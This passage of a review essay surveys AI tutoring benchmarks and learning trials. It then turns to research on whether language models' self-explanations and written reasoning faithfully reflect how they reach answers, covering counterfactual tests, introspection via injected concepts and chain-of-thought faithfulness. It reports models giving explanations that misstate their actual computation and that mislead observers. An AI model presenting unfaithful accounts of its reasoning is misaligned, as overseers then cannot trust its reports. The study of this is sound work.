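| Llama 3.1, 8B | 70% | 61% | 67% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 91% | 63% | 70% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 50% | 82% | 70% |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro (tutoring) | 94% | 64% | 68% | 67% |
| ScienceTutor, 7B (tutoring) | 62% | 37% | 48% | 42% |
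| SocraticLM, 7B (tutoring) | 73% | 39% | 39% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B (mathematics) | 88% | 6% | 7% | 5% |

Macina and colleagues conclude that mathematical skill and teaching skill appear to trade off against each other. The clearest evidence comes from comparing Qwen2.5-Math with SocraticLM, a version trained further for tutoring. The extra training raised the model's teaching score from 6% to 39% but lowered its solving score from 88% to 73%. Specialised training seems to have a similar effect in programming. In *CSTutorBench* (2026), two general-purpose Qwen models scored 79% and 78% as tutors, while a related model specialised for coding scored 52%.

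But the trade-off does not hold across the whole table. LearnLM solved the most problems and, with brief instructions, tied for the best teaching score. Among the Llama models, solving scores rose by 31 points while teaching scores hardly changed. The rank correlation between solving and teaching is positive, at about 0.2 with brief instructions and 0.5 with detailed ones, but eight models are too few to distinguish either figure from chance.

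Solving a problem alone is also easier than solving it with a confused pupil. The largest Llama model and GPT-4o were about equally good at solving problems by themselves, but in conversations where the pupil had proposed a wrong answer, the Llama model reached the right one only 19% of the time, compared with 84% for GPT-4o.

### Tutoring scores across model generations

These models are old by now. *TutorBench* (2025), a broader benchmark by Srinivasa, Che and colleagues, shows how tutoring scores changed as developers released new models. It contains 1,490 examples from six high-school science and mathematics subjects. In each example, a model has to clear up a student's confusion, give feedback on a solution, or offer a hint. Experts wrote between 3 and 39 criteria for each example, and the language model Claude Sonnet 4 judges whether a reply meets each one.

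*score = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total of the positive weights*

Important criteria have a weight of 5 and minor ones a weight of 1. Serious faults, such as giving away an answer when the student asked for a hint, have a weight of −5. Suppose an example has two important criteria, three minor ones and one possible serious fault. A reply that meets both important criteria and one minor criterion scores 11/13, or 85%. If it also gives away the answer, it scores 6/13, or 46%.

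The following scores come from Scale Labs' *TutorBench* leaderboard, and each has a margin of error of about one point. The Claude scores are for versions that reason before replying.

| Developer | Tutoring scores, from older to newer models |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o 36.1%, o3 52.8%, GPT-5 55.3%, GPT-5.2 53.5%, GPT-5.4 Pro 56.6% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro 55.7%, Gemini 3 Pro 53.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 53.0% |
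| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet 46.5%, Opus 4 49.7%, Opus 4.1 50.8%, Opus 4.5 51.2%, Opus 4.6 53.7% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick 40.2%, Muse Spark 68.6% |

OpenAI's scores rose by 19 points from GPT-4o to GPT-5 and then barely moved. Google's fell slightly, while Anthropic's rose with each model. Muse Spark scored nearly 69%, so the other models had not reached the limit of what the benchmark can measure.

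Google's decline is more surprising given how the researchers chose the examples. They kept an example only if at least three of five particular models scored below 50% on it. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the five, so this selection, if it had any effect, should have lowered its score relative to later models' scores.

The leaderboard doesn't include scores for solving problems, but Roytburg and colleagues' study of legibility reported the accuracy of three of the models that Srinivasa and colleagues tested. These three can't process images, so their tutoring scores cover only the text-only examples.

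| Model | Accuracy at solving | Tutoring score, text only |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 48.4% |
| GPT-OSS, 20B | 76% | 49.0% |
| GPT-OSS, 120B | 81% | 56.0% |

Here the better solver was also the better tutor, although the first two tutoring scores are too close to rank. The larger GPT-OSS model's reasoning had been slightly less useful than the smaller one's to weak models that continued it. Its advantage as a tutor suggests that weak models and students may need different kinds of help.

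Tutoring also remains difficult for models on newer benchmarks. In *TutorCaseBench* (2026), which uses cases of students with learning and behavioural difficulties, the best of 11 models met the grading criterion in only 55.8% of open-ended cases. Models were better at picking a suitable strategy from a list than at writing a reply that carried it out. *From Solver to Tutor* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that leading models did very well on tasks with checkable answers but had trouble applying teaching principles.

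### What the graders reward

All these scores depend on someone's idea of a good reply. The grader in *MathTutorBench* was trained to score hints and questions above solutions, so a model trained to write out complete solutions will score badly even if its solutions are clear. Qwen2.5-Math's 6% therefore reflects its tendency to write out solutions more than its ability to explain.

*TutorBench* can have the opposite bias. It grades a single reply for completeness, so a tutor that gradually leads a student to an answer may score badly. Srinivasa and colleagues tested ChatGPT's study mode, a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI designed with teachers to promote deeper learning. It scored 46.9%, compared with 55.3% for ordinary GPT-5. Study mode often gave part of an explanation and then asked the student a question. Some of its complete replies were also worse, so the single-reply format doesn't account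 for the whole difference.

Using a language model as judge is probably a smaller problem here. In a check of 250 examples, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with human experts on 78% of criteria, while the experts agreed with one another on 75%. Other graders have been checked less thoroughly or are much smaller. For *Knowledge Distillation for Automated AI Tutor Evaluation*, Al Hannan, Garcia and colleagues (2026) built a grader with 8 billion parameters. It scored Gemini 2.5 Flash (82.9%) above the newer ChatGPT 5.5 Instant (80.8%), a small difference that could easily reflect bias in the grader.

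Instructions can greatly change how a model teaches without making it any better at the subject. GPT-4o's score in *MathTutorBench* rose from 50% to 82% when the researchers gave it detailed instructions on how to teach. By default, it tends to help too much. Borchers and Shou (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?*, rated the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model above both the 70-billion-parameter version and GPT-4o for sound teaching, partly because GPT-4o's feedback was too direct.

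Newer models also tend to help pupils too much. Ai2's *TutorMoments* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, by having them take over real mathematics lessons partway through, with a simulated pupil. Experienced teachers had marked the starting points, where a tutor had to choose between making a problem easier and asking the pupil to think harder. When told only to tutor well, the models gave too much help and rarely pushed the pupil to think harder. Every model scored higher when the instructions explained the choice.

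With those instructions, the models also scored above the original human tutors, who had pushed for harder thinking in only 18% of the moments that called for it. But the teachers had looked for moments where the tutoring could have gone better, so the sample was unfair to the human tutors. The pupils were also simulated, so the study couldn't measure whether real pupils learned anything.

A poor teaching score may reflect a model's default behaviour, which a developer can change quickly, rather than a lack of ability. This makes comparisons between generations of models hard to interpret. If a newer model scores lower than an older one with the same brief instructions, it may just be more likely to finish the student's work.

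### What students learned

*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the best-known trials of a language model as a tutor. In the trial, 194 students in a Harvard physics course took two lessons, one on surface tension and one on fluid flow. Half had the first lesson with an AI tutor at home and the second in class, and the other half did the reverse. The class was a demanding comparison because students worked through problems together, with feedback from experienced instructors, instead of listening to a lecture.

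Students learned significantly more with the AI tutor, and in less time. Miller and Kestin later described the gains as approaching one standard deviation, which would move an average student to roughly the 84th percentile. But the trial tested a carefully prepared lesson as much as a model. MindShift reports that Kestin gave the tutor the same feedback notes he planned to use in class, and that it was instructed to have students try a problem before revealing the answer.

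Results across many trials are much less consistent. In November 2026 Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University reviewed the evidence on AI in education. Of the 1,686 papers in their collection, 52 could credibly test cause and effect, and 42 of those were about tools for students. AI tended to help more when students used it to understand material or guide their practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

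Two trials in the review show how widely the results vary. In Sierra Leone, 1,423 pupils worked in pairs with Google's Gemini during half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks, following objectives set by their teachers. Their scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations more than those of pupils with ordinary lessons. In the United States, 6,997 pupils practised mathematics on a computer platform with or without an AI tutor. The tutor slowed pupils' practice, and those who had it did no better overall on a later test than those who didn't.

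Trials have also tested whether tutors should withhold answers, with conflicting results. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave about 1,000 Turkish high-school students mathematics practice with GPT-4. One group used it as an ordinary chatbot and did 17% worse on a later exam without AI than students who had never had access. Another group's version had guidance from teachers and instructions to give hints instead of answers, which largely prevented the harm. Both groups used the same model, so its ability to solve problems can't explain the difference.

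In a trial of 199 American college students, however, Cao and colleagues found that GPT-5 taught better when it immediately gave the answer and an explanation than when it began with encouragement and hints. Students felt more encouraged and independent with the hints, but learned less. Walker and colleagues suggest that the content of the guidance may matter more than whether the tutor withholds the answer, and the hints in the Turkish study had come from teachers. A benchmark that always rewards withholding the answer may therefore give the worse tutor a higher score.

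Like the players who misjudged advice from human experts, students are not reliable judges of how well a chatbot helps them learn. In a trial of 344 pupils in England, those who took notes understood and remembered a text better than those who used only a chatbot, yet pupils preferred the chatbot and thought it more helpful.

### Stronger and weaker models with comparable students

Most trials compare one AI tutor with a class, a textbook or no help, and they use different subjects and tests, so nobody can combine their results to rank models. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) compared AI tutors directly by randomly assigning each adult to one of several AI tutors, a human tutor or a control group. After exclusions, 2,383 people remained.

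Participants took a 27-question test in either mathematics or verbal reasoning, in the style of the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an American exam for admission to postgraduate study. They reviewed their mistakes for about five minutes, spent an hour with their tutor, and then took a second test with new questions of matching difficulty. The control group watched unrelated videos for the hour. All the AI tutors had the same brief instructions for each subject.

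The table gives the average improvement for the 12 AI tutors that taught both subjects, adjusted for starting scores. The last column averages how often each tutor's sessions contained six behaviours that educational research recommends, such as asking students to explain their reasoning.

| Tutor | Improvement (percentage points) | Recommended behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, extra-high reasoning | 16.0 | 87% |
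| GPT-5.5 Pro | 15.7 | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.4 | 69% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14.3 | 66% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 14.1 | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, reasoning off | 13.6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.5 | 74% |
| Gemma 4, 31B | 13.1 | 71% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 13.0 | 73% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.6 | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 12.2 | 82% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 12.1 | 66% |
| Human tutors | 14.9 | 61% |
| No tutoring | 7.8 | |

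Subtracting the control group's improvement gives teaching values from 4.3 to 8.2 points. The differences between the AI tutors could easily be due to chance (p = 0.755). Students taught by GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma 4, which are small, cheap models, improved nearly as much as students taught by much larger models.

Stronger models may still teach better. Each average is uncertain by about 2.4 points in either direction, so the trial could easily miss a three-point difference between two tutors, which is about half the average teaching value of 6.15 points. There are also some hints that stronger models have an advantage. OpenAI's three models finished in order of price and size, Google's Pro model beat its Flash models, and Opus 4.8 did better with reasoning than without. Across the 12 tutors, the correlation between cost and improvement was 0.38. But Opus 5, which is newer than Opus 4.8, finished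 near the bottom.

Google's Flash models allow a rough comparison over time. Northcutt and colleagues report that scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of tasks carried out through a computer's command line, rose from 76% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 89% for 3.8 Flash. Version 3.8 came out too late for the trial, but students in the trial improved by 14.3 points with version 3.5, 12.1 with 3.6 and 14.1 with 3.7, so teaching value shows no sign of rising with technical skill.

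The GRE may give stronger models little opportunity to use their extra ability. Its mathematics stops at high-school algebra, and even a perfect solver can score only about 52 percentage points higher than students who start at 48%. An hour with a tutor that could answer every question closed about 12% of the skill gap. The amount a person can learn in an hour may be what limits progress here.

Much of the benefit may also have come from practice. Northcutt and colleagues had no group that worked through GRE problems alone, so they could not separate the tutor's effect from that of an hour of suitable exercises. In mathematics, students who solved more practice problems correctly improved more, and faster replies were associated with more conversation and more practice. GPT-5.5 Pro typically took 31 seconds to reply, compared with 1.9 seconds for GPT-5.4 mini. A stronger model might therefore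 lose some of its advantage by keeping students waiting, though reply time did not predict which tutors' students improved most.

The trial also raises doubts about grading tutors by their behaviour. Human tutors showed the fewest recommended behaviours but produced one of the larger improvements, while Opus 5 showed the most and produced one of the smaller ones. Among the AI tutors, the rank correlation between behaviours and improvement is almost zero. The human figure is less comparable because humans tutored by video call and the AIs by typed chat, but that difference can't explain the lack of correlation among the AI tutors. Expert tutors also found clear differences in quality between the models' lesson plans, but these did not show up reliably in students' scores.

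All 12 tutors used fairly recent models, so the trial does not show whether students learn more from them than they would have from GPT-4o with the same instructions. Testing that would require an older model, many more students per tutor, and a subject hard enough that the models differ in accuracy.

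## Whether models' explanations of their own answers predict what they do

People ask models to explain their own answers as well as subjects such as algebra. A model's explanation of why it answered that a patient has heart disease, for example, can be medically sound without being faithful to how the model reached that answer. Researchers usually test such explanations by their counterfactual simulatability, or how much they help an observer predict the model's other answers. Recent studies disagree about whether the explanations help with this at all, and about whether larger models explain themselves better.

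### One prediction, with and without the explanation

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the test. GPT-5.2 read a short profile of an employee and answered that the employee was likely to leave the company soon. Its explanation put most weight on how recently the employee had joined. The researchers then altered the profile to give the employee more education and a longer tenure. Another language model, acting as the observer, had to predict how GPT-5.2 would answer the altered question.

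The observer makes this prediction twice, once knowing only GPT-5.2's original answer and once also knowing its explanation. Anyone who believes the explanation should expect the answer to change, because the main reason for the original answer is gone. When the researchers gave GPT-5.2 the altered profile, its answer did change. They measure the value of the explanations by the difference in accuracy between the observer's two sets of predictions over thousands of such cases.

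*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong et al., 2023) was the first paper to apply this kind of test to explanations that language models write in their own words. If a model writes that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. GPT-4 failed such a test when it answered that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because people in Morocco seldom eat pork, but then answered that pork belly would not be hard to find there.

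Chen and colleagues mainly measured precision, the share of altered questions on which the model gave the answer its explanation implied. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored about 80% on questions with two possible answers, which the researchers considered low. To check the test, they made a model defend an answer it had not chosen. Precision fell from 83% to 38%, so the test can detect a bad explanation. Precision did not correlate with how plausible people found the explanations, so training a model to write explanations that people like may not make them more accurate about the model.

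However, Chen and colleagues did not measure how well observers could predict the model's answers without the explanations. A score of 80% would be impressive if observers could otherwise only guess, but much less so if they could reach 75% from the original answer alone.

### Gains that level off as models grow

Mayne and colleagues added the missing comparison. They also divided the improvement by the largest improvement possible, since an observer who already predicts well has less to gain:

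*normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (100% − accuracy without)*

The normalised gain is similar to the share of the skill gap closed, but it uses perfect prediction in place of the teacher's score. For GPT-5.2, explanations raised the observers' average accuracy from 72.5% to 82.05%, which is 9.55 of a possible 27.5 points, or a normalised gain of 34.7%.

The study tested 18 models on seven sets of yes-or-no decisions, including medical predictions, forecasts of who earns a high income, and moral dilemmas about a car that must hit one of two groups of people. Except in the moral dilemmas, each altered question was another real case from the same data that differed from the original in at most two features. Five language models acted as observers. The table gives the normalised gain for each model, with a margin of error of two or three points.

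| Family | Normalised gain, from the smallest model to the largest |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 0.6B 11.0%, 1.7B 15.8%, 4B 24.2%, 8B 29.2%, 14B 33.9%, 32B 35.6% |
| Gemma 3 | 1B 17.5%, 4B 36.5%, 12B 33.7%, 27B 34.9% |
| GPT-5 | nano 32.8%, mini 34.3%, GPT-5.2 34.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | Haiku 26.8%, Sonnet 33.8%, Opus 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 | Flash 30.8%, Pro 28.4% |

Every model's explanations helped predict what it would do. Among small models the gain rose steeply with size, then levelled off at about 4 billion parameters for Gemma and 14 billion for Qwen. The large commercial models did no better. Claude Opus 4.5 had a clearly lower gain than the 4-billion-parameter Gemma, although it is a far more capable model. Letting models reason for longer before answering helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 only slightly and GPT-5.2 not at all.

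Self-explanation stopped improving while general ability kept rising. This may not mean that explanation fell behind performance on these tasks, because the tasks may have given stronger models little chance to perform better either. Where outcomes were recorded, only about 58% of answers matched them, pooled over all the models. A short profile may not contain enough information to predict who will leave a job.

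The explanations also fell well short of the best possible result. An observer who always knew the largest Qwen model's most likely answer would have had a normalised gain of 77.8%, not 100%, because models sometimes answer the same question differently. The model's explanations produced a gain of 35.6%, less than half of that.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers make a wrong prediction after seeing it. This happened in 15% of cases for the smallest Qwen model and in 6–9% for the commercial models, though some of these observers might have been wrong even without the explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the car continue straight into four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that with equal numbers it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, so that going straight would kill the women, it chose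 to swerve into the men.

### A model's own explanation and another model's

An explanation could help an observer predict a model's answers without revealing anything specific to that model. For example, any sensible account of why an employee might leave could improve the observer's guess. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer.

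Claude Sonnet 4.5 also predicted that the employee would leave, but it cited low pay, a junior position, age and education. All five observers predicted a model's behavior correctly when they had that model's own explanation and incorrectly when they had the other model's.

On average the difference was much smaller. For the three best models in each family, the normalised gain was 30–36% with their own explanations and 28–33% with another model's. The advantage of a model's own explanations ranged from 1.7 percentage points for Gemma to 4.3 for GPT-5. A model's own explanations therefore seem to contain some information about it that another model's explanations lack, but another model's explanations provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit.

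Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found a similar pattern with questions about short passages of text. When an observer was given a Llama model's step-by-step reasoning, the share of that model's answers it predicted exactly rose by 24.0 percentage points. When the observer used the same reasoning to predict two other models' answers, the share rose by an average of 18.2 percentage points. Most of the benefit must have come from what the reasoning revealed about the passage, such as whether the passage contained the answer.

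### Editing a question to change one's own answer

Model size had a much stronger effect in a different test. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had a model classify a text, then edit the text as little as possible to change the model's own classification. The model then classified the edited text, with no outside observer involved. They called an edit faithful if the classification changed.

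Researchers tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with between 1 billion and just over 70 billion parameters. The two tasks were deciding whether a film review was positive or negative and judging how one sentence logically relates to another. Each doubling in model size was associated with a rise of 12 percentage points in the share of successful edits, after controlling for the task, model family and style of instructions. Larger models also concentrated their edits more on the words that people had marked as important.

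That rate can't continue for long. Going from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters takes about six doublings, which at 12 points each would add 72 points to a score capped at 100. The figure describes small models catching up on two fairly easy tasks, and is compatible with the levelling off that Mayne and colleagues saw among larger models.

The test measures skill at editing as well as a model's knowledge of itself. If a model changes "a dull film" to "a delightful film", its own verdict will probably change, but so would almost any reader's. Kalyvas and colleagues did not check whether a different model's edits would have worked as well. They found that asking models to identify the key evidence before editing made the edits look more like human reasoning but less likely to change the answer, so an explanation can become more convincing while describing the model less accurately.

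### Odd behaviour in ordinary conversations

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) got a far less encouraging result in *Would This Change Your Answer?* by testing behaviour that nobody had set up in advance. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for anything unexpected in the responses. For each case it found, Claude edited the prompt, usually 5 to 15 times, and measured how often the behaviour still occurred.

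For example, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model had to explain code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from zero up to one less than the first input, then adds the second input. With inputs of 10 and 2, it returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave a wrong range, such as 2 to 9, in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma was wrong in only 1 of 30. The names "max" and "min" evidently caused the error, although Gemma traced each step of the arithmetic correctly.

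The researchers used each investigation to write yes-or-no questions for an observer, such as whether renaming the inputs would change the behaviour. The right answer was yes if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and no if the change was at most 15 points. They left out edits whose effect fell in between.

Two models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 397 billion, were then asked to explain their own odd behaviour. Neither model's explanations improved the predictions of any of the five observers, which ranged from a 12-billion-parameter model to Claude Opus 4.8.

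Karvonen and colleagues gave an observer three tools for examining a model's internal activity, including one that describes activations in plain English. None of them improved on simply reading the conversation. The plain-English descriptions usually included both the feature of the prompt that mattered and the resulting behaviour, but almost never the causal link between them.

### Why the results differ

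The studies put quite different demands on an explanation:

| Study | What the models had to explain | Who made the predictions | Comparison without the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Answers to factual questions and choices between two replies | People, with language models as stand-ins | None |
| Mayne and colleagues | Yes-or-no decisions about short profiles and dilemmas | Five language models | Same observer, with the original answer only |
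| Kalyvas and colleagues | Classifications of reviews and pairs of sentences | Nobody; the model edited the text itself | None |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Unexpected behaviour in open-ended conversations | Five language models | Same observer, with the conversation only |

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks were different. A profile lists a handful of features, and the altered question changes one or two of them, so an explanation that names the important features will usually be relevant. In a real conversation, the cause of an answer could be any phrase, or the names in a piece of code, and the explanation may not mention it. Karvonen and colleagues also looked for unexpected behaviour, which a model's usual account of itself is probably least likely to cover.

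The average normalised gain varied widely between tasks even within the study by Mayne and colleagues. It was 43% for predicting diabetes but only 6% for the moral dilemmas, where explanations from every Gemma model made observers' predictions worse. In an additional test with questions designed to expose social prejudice, the gains for two models were 9% and 3%.

Explanations also help stronger observers less. In that study, the three weaker observers improved by 11 or 12 percentage points and the two stronger ones by about 5. The stronger observers had less room to improve because they predicted better to begin with, but they also achieved a smaller share of the improvement still possible, about 23% compared with 33–36%. An explanation of fixed quality therefore helps less as the people or programs reading it learn to predict the model without it.

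Comparing observers' predictions with and without the explanation can also make explanations look more informative than they are. When the model gave the same answer to both questions, observers wrongly predicted a change in 17–39% of cases without the explanation and 12–20% with it. Some of the measured gain may therefore come from reminding observers why the original answer still makes sense, which another model's explanation could also do.

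The format of an explanation also affects how well it helps predict a model's answers. Hong and Roth had three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters answer questions about short passages. They gave GPT-5 mini different kinds of explanation to help it predict the models' answers to other questions about the same passages.

| Kind of explanation | Gain in exactly correct predictions (percentage points) |
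|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The sentence in the passage that most influenced the answer | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| The same kind of evidence, rewritten in fluent prose by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| An explanation written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The single most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

To find the influential sentences, the researchers changed parts of the passage and observed how the answer changed. Reporting these sentences in a fixed template worked several times better than the explanation the model gave after answering. Rewriting the evidence to sound more natural removed most of its value.

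Mayne and colleagues found, however, that the Qwen models' short explanations to users, averaging 135 words, helped observers predict behavior more than the models' private step-by-step reasoning, which averaged 722 words. Observers may struggle to find the decisive reason in the longer text. Whether reasoning helps with prediction is a separate question from whether it truthfully shows how a model reached its answer.

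### What people gained

Language models made the predictions in most of these experiments, and people may not benefit in the same way. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

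Each figure rests on only 700 predictions, so a larger study might find a somewhat different gain in accuracy. The participants also saw each question twice, so some of the added confidence may have come from the second look. Still, the explanations made people much more confident but hardly more accurate, which is worrying. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, and abandoned a correct prediction. Participants did best when an explanation stated a definite criterion they could apply to the new question.

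Language models making the same kind of predictions improved far more, by about 30 points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. Part of that gain may come from the models answering more often. On one type of question, the weaker model scored only 40.5% without explanations, worse than guessing, probably because it often declined to predict.

On questions that people had also answered, a language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Chen and colleagues had earlier found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, but that agreement was only moderate. How much explanations improve a language model's predictions is therefore a poor estimate of how much they would improve a user's.

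### Adding 36 and 59

These tests observe a model only from the outside. In a few simple cases, researchers have traced the calculation inside a model and compared it with the model's own description. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the total, and another computes its last digit exactly. Together they give 95, the only number in the low or middle nineties that ends in 5.

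When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15 and carry the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written but had to develop its own internal method for doing it, and that training did not require it to connect the two.

The schoolbook explanation isn't faithful to how the model adds, though it is easy to check and would teach a child better than the true one. The prediction test would not reveal this, because an observer who believed that the model carries the 1 would expect it to add other small numbers correctly, and it usually does. A test that could reveal it would need sums on which carrying the 1 and the model's actual method fail in different ways.

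Tracing is also hard to apply more widely. The fuller account, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), covers a small production model. According to Anthropic, the method captured only a fraction of the computation even for short prompts. People needed several hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words.

### Training a model to describe itself

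If models explain themselves poorly because they have only copied human explanations, training them on facts about themselves should help. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, using three kinds of fact that researchers can establish by experiment.

The first concerned features, which are directions in a model's activity like those other researchers had looked for in AlphaZero. If a direction becomes active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description would be "city names". The researchers took features from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and inserted each direction into another model's input as if it were a word. They trained several models to respond with the matching description.

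To score a new description, a separate program used it to predict how active the direction would be on each word of a text. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity, multiplied by 100. The researchers also tested the explaining models on two kinds of material not used in training: the complete activity at one point in the network, and the difference in activity between two similar inputs.

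| Model describing the 8B Llama 3.1 | New features | Complete activity | Differences in activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model, after training | 45.6 | 50.6 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3, 8B, after training | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Qwen3, 8B, after training | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B, after training | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B, with a better starting translation | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
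| The same model, without this training | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

The small model described itself better than a model almost nine times its size described it. It did better on complete activity even without the training. The larger model's greater general ability evidently did not make up for its being a different model from the one it described.

However, the larger model was at a disadvantage because its internal lists of numbers are longer than the small model's. It needed an extra layer to translate between them, and had to learn that translation during training. When the researchers prepared the translation beforehand, the large model caught up on new features and closed part of the gap elsewhere. The older Llama 3 also did almost as well as the model itself. Performance seems to depend on how similar two models' internal activity is, and a model is most similar to itself.

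The other two kinds of fact concerned what would change the model's answer. For one, the researchers added a hint such as "Hint: A" to a multiple-choice question, and the model had to say whether its answer would change without the hint, and to what. Before training on such facts, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model got both parts right 8.9% of the time. It predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that about half the answers would change. After training, it got both parts right 83.4% of the time. A Llama model of the same size, trained on the same facts about Qwen, reached 58.1%.

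The third task was to predict what would happen if researchers replaced some of the model's internal activity with activity from a different sentence. For instance, they might insert activity from a sentence about Rome while the model completed one about Paris. Training raised Qwen's score from 5.0% to 64.0%, compared with 54.1% for the Llama model.

These large improvements from modest training support the idea that models explain themselves badly partly because nobody has rewarded them for doing it well. The experiments do not show whether larger models learn to explain themselves better than smaller ones, because Li and colleagues compared different explainers of the same model. Comparing sizes would require training each model to explain itself and testing them all in the same way.

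### Predicting one's behaviour without looking inside

Karvonen and colleagues trained models on a much wider range of facts and reached a different view of what such training teaches. They used the results of their investigations to train the same two models, with 8 billion and 397 billion parameters, to say whether a given edit to a prompt would change the model's own behaviour. After training on nearly 40,000 examples each, both models improved substantially, including on conversations from a different source and on questions with planted hints that the training had not covered.

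But they only reached about the level of Claude Opus 4.8, which had read the conversations but had no access to the models' internal activity. The researchers also trained two small models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, to predict each other as well as themselves. If a model could draw on information about its own workings, it should have predicted itself better than the other model did after training on the same examples, but neither did. The models had apparently learned their own tendencies the way an attentive outsider would.

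Li and colleagues had found an advantage for self-prediction with the same pair of models, but with only one kind of hint. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why their result differs. The advantage may be fragile, or a model may have to learn its general habits from the examples before it can use any inside information, which would take far more examples when the behaviour is so varied.

The researchers also trained both models to write full explanations, listing the causes of a behaviour and the edits that would demonstrate them. These explanations helped the weakest observers and misled the strongest. The trained models named specific causes confidently but were often wrong. Weak observers made so many mistakes on their own that such explanations could still help them on balance. Strong observers had usually reached a better conclusion from the conversation, then abandoned it after reading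 the explanation.

On questions with planted hints, the larger model became better at telling when the hint had determined its answer. Its accuracy rose from 59% to 68%, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 64% from reading the same conversations. The smaller model did not improve. This is one sign that size helps a model learn to explain itself, but the comparison covers only two models, from different generations, and other differences between them could also account for the result.

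### Asking a model to notice a planted thought

In 2025 Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, published a test of whether models can report on their internal activity without special training. The experimenter finds the pattern of activity that corresponds to a concept, adds it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asks whether the model detects an injected "thought" and what it is about. Because the experimenter chose the concept, the model's answer can be checked.

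Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about a fifth of trials under the best conditions. Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models Lindsey tested, generally did best. That suggests some improvement across generations, but the pattern was uneven and depended on how developers had trained the models after their initial training on text.

The result is easy to overstate, because an injected concept can affect what a model writes without the model detecting the injection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) therefore gives credit only when the model reports an injected thought about the right word or a closely related one. A response that denies detecting anything but mentions the model's "usual thoughts" about the word gets no credit.

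Models may also say yes because the question is leading. In one version of the test, from *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), the researchers tell the model they will inject a thought in half the trials. A model that always claimed to detect one would be right half the time, so the rate of false alarms matters as much as the rate of detections. The researchers reran this version with an additional control condition.

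The title of *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) suggests a further limit. If the ability is content-agnostic, a model can detect that something has disturbed its activity without being able to identify it reliably. This might help a model detect tampering, but it would be little use for explaining an ordinary answer, such as whether a model rejected a loan application because of the applicant's income or postcode.

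## Whether larger models' written reasoning reflects how they reach answers

A model writes its chain of thought before its answer, so the steps can affect the answer, unlike an explanation written afterwards. But the answer may already be settled before the model writes the first step, in which case the steps only justify it. In 2023 a team almost entirely from Anthropic reported signs that this was more common in larger models. If so, written reasoning would become a worse guide to how models reach their answers as their performance improves. Later studies have disputed both the measurements and what they mean.

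### Cutting short, corrupting and removing the steps

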